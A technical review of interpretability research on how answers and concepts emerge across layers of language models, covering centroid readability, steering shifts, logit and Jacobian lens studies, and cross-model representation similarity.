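Rana took the questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The answers were 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. The questions covered eight relations, or types of fact, and several relations had the same kind of answer. "Argentina", for example, could be a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. Each question came in up to three wordings, including casual ones.

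For every question, Rana recorded the hidden state at the last position of the prompt after each layer. The average state for an answer is its centroid:

c_a = (1/n_a) · Σ h_q

The sum runs over the n_a questions that the model answered with a, and h_q is the hidden state for question q. The sum includes questions the model got wrong, so a question about an Argentinian that the model answered with "Chile" contributes to the centroid of Chile.

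Rana built the centroids from questions about half the subjects and tested them on questions about the other half. For each test question, Rana found the nearest centroid among answers of the same kind. Readability is the share of test questions whose nearest centroid belongs to the answer the model gave. Guessing among 24 countries would give about 4%. A few dimensions of the hidden state take extreme values and would otherwise dominate the distances, so Rana first kept the 128 directions in which the states varied most and rescaled them to have equal variance.

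### The onset layer

Readability was low in the early layers, jumped within a single layer and then climbed more slowly to a peak. Rana defines the onset layer as the first layer where readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Layers | Onset layer | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 (47%) | 32% | 71% | 94% |
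| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 (71%) | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 (62%) | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 (62%) | 35% | 74% | 86% |

Rana used two controls to estimate how high readability could be without the model's help. When Rana paired each question with the answer to a randomly chosen other question, readability was 6% to 8%. When Rana replaced the hidden state with a vector based only on the question's spelling, it was 11% to 18%, because spelling can hint at the answer. A Japanese-sounding name, for example, makes "Japan" a good guess. Before the jump, readability was already between 20% and 55%. Rana suggests that this early signal comes from information the model has about the subject's name before it retrieves the fact.

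Like a token's rank, readability could exaggerate how sudden the change is. It also depends on the rescaling, so Rana measured tightness as well, using the original states:

tightness = (average squared distance of centroids from their common centre) / (average squared distance of questions from their own centroid)

Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. It grew by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 over the two steps into and out of the onset layer, which is 16% to 32% of the total rise on a logarithmic scale. If the rise had been even across layers, those steps would have accounted for 5% to 13%. Tightness then kept rising for about ten layers, so the states had only begun to gather when the answer became readable.

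### Other relations, wordings and output words

Questions about citizenship share more than their answers, so their centroids might encode the type of question. To check this, Rana built centroids from one relation and tested them on others. At 90% of model depth, readability was 91% in Llama-3.1-8B, 90% in Gemma, 85% in Qwen and 76% in Llama-3.2-1B. For ordinary centroids on the same kinds of answer, it was 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. A centroid for Argentina built from questions about people can therefore also identify Argentina in questions about towns and films, though less reliably in the smallest model.

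Rewording the questions made almost no difference. Centroids built only from plain questions identified the answers to reworded questions about as well as ordinary centroids did, with 94% readability in Llama-3.1-8B.

All questions answered with "Argentina" lead to the same output word. To test whether the centroids merely reflected this shared word, Rana removed from each state its components along the unembedding rows of all tokens in the 62 answer names, then rebuilt the centroids. Readability stayed at 94% in Llama-3.1-8B and changed by at most one percentage point in the other models. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect either.

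Once those components are removed, the logit lens gives all the answer tokens the same logit, so it can no longer rank them, but the centroids still identify the answer. The states must therefore contain information about the answer that does not appear in the answer token's logit. Some of this information could still relate to output, because the states may keep components along the output directions of related words, such as "Buenos" for Argentina.

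The centroids also matched the model's own answer better than the true answer. When two models answered a question differently, each model's state at the onset layer was closer to its centroid for its own answer than to its centroid for the other model's answer in 66% to 88% of cases. Centroids built from the true answers identified the true answer for 61% to 75% of test questions, while the ordinary centroids identified the model's answer for 86% to 94%.

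### Moving a state from one answer to another

Rana then tested whether the models use what the centroids capture. For questions that a model had answered wrongly, Rana shifted the hidden state at one layer by the difference between two centroids:

h′ = h + (c_right − c_given)

Suppose the centroid is (2, 1) for Chile and (5, 3) for Argentina. A state of (2.5, 0.5) leads the model to answer "Chile". The shift adds the difference between the centroids, (3, 2), which moves the state to (5.5, 2.5). The state is now near the centroid for Argentina, but it keeps whatever distinguished this question from others answered with "Chile".

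Each model had between 121 and 233 such questions, and Rana tried the shift at seven depths. Before the onset, the shift corrected at most 1% of the wrong answers. At 90% of depth, it corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, 94% in Qwen and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random shifts of the same length changed the reply in 14% to 34% of cases but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4%. Shifting a state towards a third, randomly chosen answer also produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases.

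The early shifts were also much smaller, because centroids move apart with depth. At 20% of depth, the average shift was 3% to 5% as long as the state, and at 90% it was 42% to 49% as long. To separate the effect of length from that of depth, Rana compared shifts of similar relative length on either side of the onset. The last full shift before the onset corrected at most 1% of answers, while a half-length shift at or after the onset corrected 4% to 16%.

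In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana found that shifting the state by 17% of its length corrected 36% of wrong answers at the onset layer but at most 2% at earlier layers. Increasing the shift at those earlier layers to 44% still corrected no more than 4%, the same as a random shift.

Rana suggests that early shifts fail because the answer reaches the last position only at the onset and overwrites anything added earlier, but did not test this. If this explanation is right, the model may have retrieved the answer before the onset at another position, such as the person's name.

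The high success rates near the output are weaker evidence than they seem, because a large late shift also moves the state along the output directions of the two answer words. It could therefore write the new answer almost directly into the logits. For this reason, Rana gives more weight to the sharp difference at the onset and the failure of random shifts. Removing the output directions from the shift would show how much of the effect depends on them.

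### Near misses

A wrong answer was a near miss if the model picked the right option in at least three of the four multiple-choice versions of the question that Rana asked, which listed the options in different orders. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen, 52% in Gemma and 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random guessing would pass this test about 5% of the time, so the 6% for Llama-3.2-1B is close to chance.

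Rana calls the remaining wrong answers gaps in knowledge. To see whether the hidden state distinguishes these gaps from near misses, Rana ranked the centroids by distance from the hidden state at the onset layer. The right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 for near misses and between 4 and 8 for gaps. The table gives the AUC of this rank and two other scores (0.5 is chance).

| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
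|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer's centroid at the onset | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Rank of the right answer in the final output | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its own reply | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The value of 0.82 for Llama-3.2-1B suggests its few near misses were not mainly lucky guesses. In the other three models, the final output separated the two groups slightly better than the centroids did, which agrees with Villuri and colleagues' conclusion that much supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The centroids show that the right answer is often a close competitor as soon as answers become readable, many layers before the output.

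### A concept or a plan to say a word?

Rana acknowledges that these tests cannot distinguish a concept of Argentina from a plan to say "Argentina". Every question that contributes to the centroid has the same answer. A model could form its plan in the middle layers and store it along directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't use, so removing the output directions would leave the plan intact. The shifts can't distinguish the two either, because replacing one plan with another would also change the reply. To do so, researchers need prompts that involve Argentina but have a different answer.

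The results for sports also leave open how general the pattern is. At the onset, readability rose by 7 to 19 percentage points for sports and by 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. At 90% of depth, it was 63% to 90% for sports and 89% to 94% for the other kinds. Sports were the only answers that were not names, but there were at most ten of them, all from one relation, so the cause of the difference is unclear. All the questions were short and had answers from a closed list, so results for open-ended answers could differ.

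The centroid method works the same way for every answer on the list, but it needs several questions for each answer, and the researcher has to group them by answer first. It can only test for concepts the researcher already has in mind.

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoided the shared output word by giving models sequences that followed the same pattern in two vocabularies with no words in common. For example, "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the pattern ABBA. Hidden states for the same pattern were most alike in the middle layers, and a classifier trained on one vocabulary worked best on the other at similar depths. The words themselves became harder to identify from the hidden states there.

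A plan to say a particular word cannot explain this similarity, although a plan such as "repeat the first word" might. The experiment supports a representation that is stable across wordings, but a repetition pattern is a much simpler concept than a country. Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen3 and report such a stage in the middle layers of several model families. This does not show that the families all represent repetition patterns in the same way.

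### Why models might form the same concepts

Two hypotheses suggest that different models share concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a small summary of most physical systems contains nearly everything that matters for predicting distant events. A gear has an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the machine will do. Under this hypothesis, people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. Agreement is more plausible for the concept of a tree than for the concept of justice, which depends on human instincts and history as well as on the physical world.

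*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which one system's concept is guaranteed to have a translation in another's. The concept must account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and any one of those parts must be enough to infer it. A coin's bias is an example because, once it is known, the first thousand tosses don't help predict the next thousand, and either set is enough to estimate the bias closely. Whether a language model has learned such a concept is still an empirical question.

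*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are like different shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should end up with similar representations. Huh and colleagues argue that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them, and that larger models are more likely to find a shared solution.

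To compare two models whose hidden states have different coordinates, they looked at which inputs each model treats as similar. For each input x, they found its k nearest neighbours in model A, N_A(x), and in model B, N_B(x), and calculated the overlap:

overlap = average over x of |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k

If seven of an input's ten neighbours are the same in both models, its overlap is 0.7. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar neighbours. In comparisons of captions with their matching images, language models that predicted text better also had more overlap with vision models.

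### How similar are representations in different models?

Language models from different companies share neighbours, especially at similar relative depths. Wolfram and Schein's *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared 24 open models using 2,048 web texts. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten neighbours, when about 0.05 would be expected by chance. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six, while Llama's own layers 10 and 30 shared none. For every pair of models, layers at corresponding depths agreed more on average than other layers.

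However, shared neighbours need not reflect a shared concept. At the earlier layers, many of the ice-climbing text's neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Agreement was also much weaker when Wolfram and Schein gave one model English texts and the other their German translations. Translation should have mattered less if the neighbours depended mainly on meaning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on related philosophical grounds that similarity between models does not by itself determine what their representations are about.

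The evidence for convergence depends strongly on the measure used. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between inputs in one model with those in another and equals 1 if the two patterns are proportional. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that raw CKA scores can be high even for unrelated representations if the states have many dimensions and the sample is small. Studies often report only the best match among all pairs of layers, which further inflates the scores of deep models.

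To correct for both effects, they randomly re-paired the inputs, recalculated the similarity many times and took a high value, τ, that unrelated data would rarely exceed. For a raw score s with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

corrected score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 therefore becomes 0.2. Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. CKA's correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but that there is little evidence they converge on the overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, similarly argue that neighbour overlap is much weaker evidence than the original hypothesis requires.

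Similarity may also be lower in the layers where answers emerge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared instruction-tuned models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. It divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The scores were not corrected for inflation as Gröger and colleagues recommend, but inflation should affect both parts of a model, so it probably doesn't explain the drop.

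High similarity in the first half may have little to do with training. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, because they share an architecture and received the same inputs. Usama and Chang also report that models share information about whether an answer is correct but hardly use it. The evidence for this is weak, since a probe transferred between models was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome.

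Wolfram and Schein, by contrast, found that models agreed about as much in late layers as in early ones. They used ordinary web text, which every model simply had to continue. When they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B on instructions, the late layers agreed much less. Models from different companies may therefore diverge in late layers partly because they have learned to begin their replies differently.

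### Carrying a concept from one model to another

Another approach is to translate a concept's direction from one model's coordinates into another's and test whether it has the same effect. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) did this with linear maps and found that directions from smaller models could also control larger ones.

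Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used the Jacobian lens to give every word its own direction at each layer:

v_t = J_ℓᵀ u_t

Here u_t is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, adjusted for the final normalisation, and J_ℓ is the average effect of layer ℓ on later outputs. Moving the hidden state along v_t makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later.

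Researchers compared how 1,456 words were arranged in 23 language models from five families, using a version of CKA that corrects for sample size. Average similarity between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of depth. Much of this similarity comes from the output step, since the unembedding rows alone gave 0.64. Word co-occurrence explained only a little of it, since similarity was still 0.72 after the researchers removed its influence.

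They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. A good translation of the direction for "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburettor", as the receiving model's own direction for "dog" does. Across thousands of other words, the effects of the translated directions and the receiving model's own had a rank correlation of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones.

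The method also worked between language and vision. Murphy and Brostow translated the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a language model into a model that reads images, then added it to part of a photograph's representation. The second model identified an elephant there. Across similar tests, it identified the new object 92% of the time. In image classifiers that had never been trained on text, translated directions raised the right class's score, but their effect was 23% as large as that of the classifier's own directions. About two-thirds of the translated directions' effect applied equally to closely related classes.

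This is the most direct evidence that a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. But the directions are defined by their effect on output words or classes, so the uncertainty about Rana's centroids applies here too. Two models could share a way of promoting the word "elephant" without sharing everything else they represent about elephants. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) similarly notes that a successful transfer in its experiments shows what a direction does in the second model but not that the two representations are identical.

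Results for meaning beyond individual words are less consistent. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), concepts that often occur together formed clusters in three of four models, but true synonyms did so only in Mistral. According to the paper, this pattern fits shared statistics in the training text better than a deeper shared understanding of meaning.

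### Why similar timing is weak evidence

Answer tokens could emerge at about 80% of depth in several model families without the models representing the answers in the same way. For example, the final top token in the previous section's random network typically entered the top ten at about 75% of depth. A second network with different random weights would give the same figure, but the two networks would share no representations.

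Different timing is not evidence against shared representations either. The onset Rana measured came at 47% of depth in Llama-3.1-8B and 71% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the 24 countries could still have the same arrangement in both models once their answers become readable. Rana compared states only with centroids from the same model, which does not test this possibility.

To run such a test, researchers could fit a rotation from Llama to Qwen on the centroids of 50 answers, apply it to Llama's centroids for the other 12, and check whether each one lands closest to Qwen's centroid for the same answer. Random guessing would be right about one time in 12.

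## Do earlier layers hold concepts other than the coming answer?

Middle layers often represent concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Llama-2 translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers and the Chinese character only near the end. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, replacing the internal representation of an unstated "spider" with that of "ant" changes the number of legs in the model's answer from 8 to 6. These results suggest that the last layers turn a concept into a particular word. But some of the logit lens readings may occur because the output step favours English tokens, and an independent test on an open model reproduced only part of the evidence.

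### Groups of related tokens

Geva and colleagues, who introduced saturation events, also studied what the parts of an MLP contribute. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ

The vectors vᵢ are the same for every prompt, while the weights mᵢ depend on the input. Multiplying vᵢ by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it promotes. One vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi", and another promotes "which", "whose" and "whom".

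Graduate students examined the 30 tokens most promoted by each of 120 vectors from a 12-layer GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, and looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens. They matched 37% of the tokens to a pattern in GPT-2 and 55% in WikiLM. For random vectors they matched 16% and 23%, so people find some patterns in almost any list of words. The gap was proportionally larger for patterns of meaning, which covered 25% of the tokens from GPT-2's vectors and 4% of those from random vectors. The students found patterns in every layer of both models.

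These vectors also affect what a model writes. When Geva and colleagues strengthened ten vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8% on prompts chosen to provoke them. The model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

A vector that promotes "coffee" and "tea" together might represent hot drinks, or it might just narrow down the next word. The method can't distinguish the two, because it passes every vector through the output step. The sum of the vectors was also much harder to interpret than the individual vectors. The students could match only 12% of the top tokens for GPT-2's whole MLP outputs, excluding function words and punctuation.

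### English before Chinese

A concept is easier to distinguish from the coming word when the logit lens shows the two in different languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 prompts whose next word was obvious and belonged to one language. One task listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word. In the other two, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. They chose single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations so they could compare the probabilities of pairs such as "花" and "flower" at every layer.

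They deliberately used the plain logit lens, because the tuned lens could turn an English intermediate into the Chinese answer and hide the effect.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply and later declined, while the Chinese word's probability rose slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. Mistral-7B and all three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern.

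Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers of the largest model into three stages:

| Layers | Entropy of the lens reading | Token energy | Leading language | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither | Combining tokens into words and larger units |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English | Working with abstract concepts |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese | Choosing words in the target language |

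An entropy of 15 bits would mean that all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, so the first-stage readings contain almost no information. Token energy, E, measures how much of a hidden state h lies along the rows of the unembedding matrix:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens)

Here u_t is the row for token t. A value of 100% would mean that the state is as close to the rows as the rows typically are to one another. In the second stage, the lens assigns high probability to an English word, but most of the state lies in directions that hardly affect any logit.

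For this reason, Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts, and they reject the simple account in which the model translates the prompt into English and the answer back. They think these concepts lie closer to English words because about 90% of the training text was English.

### Are English tokens simply favoured?

The middle state might also be neutral between languages and look English only when read through the logit lens. Suppose the first number of a toy model's hidden state represents the concept of a flower and the second represents the requested language, with positive values for Chinese.

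| Token | Row of W_U | Logit for middle state (3, 0) | Logit for last state (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | (2, −2) | 6 | −2 |
| 花 | (1, 1) | 3 | 7 |

"Flower" ranks first in the middle state because its row is longer, even though that state contains nothing about language. The later layers add (0, 4) for Chinese, and "花" then ranks first.

Nanda raises this possibility in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited reviews of Anthropic's work. English tokens are more common, so their rows may be slightly longer, which would make their logits vary more and reach the top ranks more often. Even a small difference could matter. In Llama-2-70B, the standard deviation of row lengths is about 15% of the average. If "花" had a logit of 10, an English token with a row 15% longer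 at the same angle would have a logit of 11.5 and be about 4.5 times as likely. Comparing the lengths of English and Chinese rows would help test this.

A general preference for English can't explain why the lens gives "flower" rather than "house" or "the". So the state must contain the meaning of the answer by then, whichever account is right. The accounts differ on whether that meaning is stored in a form closer to English.

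Some of the English lead may also reflect how the model splits words into tokens, since the answer in another language may lack a suitable token. When Llama-2 only had to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese token rose alongside the English one. In German, French and Russian, the English word still rose first, but 45% to 87% of the words in those languages had no token of their own.

### Latin letters before other scripts

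Later work found intermediate forms other than English. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues in which Japanese models alternated between English and Japanese in their middle layers, depending on the target language. The intermediate language therefore seems to depend on the training text. This fits both accounts, since training also determines the rows of the unembedding matrix.

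Gurgurov and colleagues studied transliteration, in which a model rewrites a word in another script while keeping its sound. When Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in the Devanagari script used for Hindi, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" from about layer 20 of 40. Together they spell "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters, although that spelling appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a larger test, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote Malayalam words in five scripts, none of them Latin. For all five, Latin spellings appeared as confident top predictions in the model's last ten layers.

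The researchers then tried to change the script without changing the content. They subtracted the average hidden state for sentences in their native script from the average for the same sentences in Latin letters, and added the difference at every layer while the model wrote. This often switched Hindi and Arabic replies to Latin letters while largely preserving their meaning. The same difference, computed only from Hindi and Arabic, also switched replies in Greek, Thai and Cyrillic scripts to Latin letters.

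Researchers used activation patching to trace the choice of script to a few attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They copied the outputs of five heads, in layers 20 to 30 of 32, from a Devanagari prompt into a Latin-script prompt. The model then wrote in Devanagari every time if they patched throughout generation, but only 36% of the time if they patched just the first token. No small group of heads had a comparable effect in the other direction.

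Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin script is a privileged base for representing language in these models. The asymmetry also fits a simpler account in which the models output Latin letters by default and the five heads override this. Either way, these late heads can change the script of the model's reply without having to supply its meaning.

### Exchanging one word for another

Researchers can test whether a model uses what a lens reads by changing the model's hidden state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues did this using the Jacobian lens's word directions. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the reply, the lens showed "Soccer", which was also the model's answer.

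They then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the state:

1. They found the combination of the two word directions that best matched the state, for example 5 × Soccer + 1 × Rugby.
2. They swapped the two amounts, giving 1 × Soccer + 5 × Rugby.
3. They left the rest of the state unchanged and ran the remaining layers.

The model now answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues from this result that the lens is more than a scoreboard, which displays a game without affecting it. But the lens defines the direction for "Rugby" by its tendency to make the model produce that word, so adding more of it should make "Rugby" more likely even if the model had stored its choice elsewhere.

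Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the hidden state just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the part that up to 16 word directions could reproduce and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it moved the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. Swapping the lens's word directions did so in 88%.

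The researchers rescaled both parts to the same length before swapping them. A part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the original vector's length, so rescaling strengthened it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The result shows that direction matters much more than variance, but the small part might have less effect at its natural size. The test also measures only what the model reports, so the remaining 93% could still represent the concept for other purposes.

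### Concepts that the model never says

Exchanging an intermediate concept is a stronger test, because the changed word is not the answer. It also addresses whether Rana's centroids represent Argentina or a plan to say "Argentina". In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider but should output only a number. Replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, the expected new answer ranked first in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

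Swapping intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping answers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept before it has the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to match. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, similar swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Preparation to output "France" can't explain these results, because the answers were words such as "Paris" and "Europe". However, the word "France" already appeared in these prompts.

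The method also works across languages. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". This is more direct evidence that an English-like representation contributes to a Chinese answer than a lens reading is. But the directions for an English word and its Chinese translation may overlap, so the swap might have changed both.

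In a more abstract case, the model had to choose between A and B after learning that its last choice had made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping the directions for these words reversed the model's choice, although it output only a letter.

### Does a lens reading predict where an intervention works?

Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, and found that a swap was more likely to work when the original concept had a strong lens reading. They measured this strength by how closely the unaltered hidden state pointed along the concept's direction. Countries had the strongest readings and the most successful swaps, while number words had the weakest readings and did poorly. The model may work with small numbers in another form, or the directions for number words may poorly match the representations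 it uses.

However, a concept's clear appearance in the lens is not enough to show that the model's output depends on it. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language, and changed García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name a famous writer in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers had made the swap only at the instruction tokens, so the model could still have taken the language directly from the passage.

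A test with line lengths avoids this problem, because the swap covered every position. When the model had to state the length of a line in characters, swapping the number in the lens changed the answer from 46 to 65. When it had to continue the text with lines of the same length, the lens showed no numbers and the same swap didn't move the line breaks. The model must still have tracked the length in some form to break the lines correctly.

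Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on multi-step facts fell to near zero, while scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU hardly changed. Scores on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce facts, fell below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Recognising a fact among options may therefore depend less on these directions than producing one does.

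### The test on an open model

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia's replication on Qwen3.6-27B gave weaker support for the interventions. Swapping the item represented in the model had a weak positive effect on its report, but changing the intermediate word worked in multilingual prompts.

For multi-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suggests many of the test pairs were too closely related. For example, the direction for "Paris" could be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for capital cities. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the capital directly, even if the model never used "France" as a separate step. Nanda doubts this explains the Claude results, where the intermediate swap took effect earlier, but the Qwen test doesn't rule out this explanation for open models.

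The replication also produced a new finding, that on ambiguous sentences the lens showed Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean". These seemed to influence how Qwen interpreted the sentence, though Nanda describes the finding as preliminary. If it holds, it would be another example of a concept about the text that is not a candidate for the next word.

### The final switch to the next token

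In Claude, concepts unrelated to the next token mostly disappear from the lens in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, but in the last few it showed "edly", the rest of the word.

A switch like this is unavoidable, because at the last layer the Jacobian lens gives the model's actual output. The depth at which it happens is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues place the concept-carrying layers between about 38% and 92% of depth. In this range, the lens's top word tended to stay the same from one position to the next, as it would if these layers represented a continuing topic. In the last layers, it changed from token to token.

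One experiment supports the starting point without using the lens. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions and recorded the hidden states at every layer. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the state for one country as the proportions changed, then switched abruptly to the other. The model seems to resolve the blend into one country at about the depth where the lens begins to show concepts. In Qwen, Nanda found that the groups of layers were less clearly separated and that the middle range consisted of two or three overlapping bands.

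Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark reached a related division in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) by deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, while the middle layers were much easier to remove. They propose four stages:

1. **Detokenisation** combines neighbouring tokens into words and phrases.
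2. **Feature engineering** builds up information about the entities and the task.
3. **Prediction ensembling** begins about halfway through, as the hidden state moves towards candidate output tokens.
4. **Residual sharpening** removes information that would interfere with the final prediction.

The last two stages resemble Wendler and colleagues' move from concepts to words, although Lad and colleagues place the shift towards output earlier. The deletion results don't show that middle layers are unimportant, because they measure average next-token prediction on general text. Many tokens in such text are easy to predict, so a model could lose a step of reasoning without much change in the average.

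### A token's role and the answer

A more controlled example comes from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, in which Li and Webb (2026) trained a small 12-layer transformer from scratch to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. If the example is "dog cat dog" (ABA), the model should complete "sun map" with "sun", and if it is "dog cat cat" (ABB), with "map".

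Li and Webb trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last position. The two query tokens were always the same but could appear in either order. A probe trained on ABA examples to predict when "sun" is correct could be detecting either that "sun" plays role A or that it is the answer. Testing the probe on ABB examples distinguishes these possibilities, because there "sun" is the answer only when it plays role B.

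| Layer (numbered from 0) | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's prediction matches the role | 100% | 71% | 27% | 0% |
| Probe's prediction matches the answer | 0% | 29% | 73% | 100% |

The two rows always add up to 100% because the labels are opposites in the test examples, but the shift from one to the other is complete within three layers. From layer 7 onward, the same direction identifies the correct answer under both patterns.

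Li and Webb conclude that the early layers represent a token's role abstractly, but the probe result alone does not show this. The last token of the query always plays role B, so detecting that the current token is "map" is enough to predict that "sun" plays role A, even if the early layers don't represent roles. The early readings could therefore come from the input itself.

Their intervention gives better evidence of an abstract concept. At the third token of the example, where ABA and ABB first differ, they replaced the average hidden state for one pattern with the average for the other. They computed the averages over many different tokens and used new tokens in the test prompts. With enough varied training data, the replacement made the model give the other pattern's answer almost every time. The hidden state therefore contained information about the pattern that wasn't tied to any particular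 input or output word.

A model could answer correctly without such a representation. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, a model could exceed 95% accuracy on new prompts, yet the intervention changed only 5% of its answers. Training on ten patterns raised the share of changed answers to 95%. Even a network without attention learned a representation that the intervention could switch. However, these were small networks trained on one artificial task, and they applied the pattern differently from the large language models in earlier work.

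### Concept or expression?

In translation and transliteration, the answer token that appears in late layers mainly reflects how the model expresses a concept. Llama-2 represents the meaning of "flower" well before "花" becomes the top prediction, and a few late attention heads can change the script of a reply while leaving its content mostly the same.

In calculations and multi-step facts, the answer can appear only in late layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 did arithmetic, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top rank in earlier layers than the answer did. The presence of these intermediate results does not mean that the model already had the answer.

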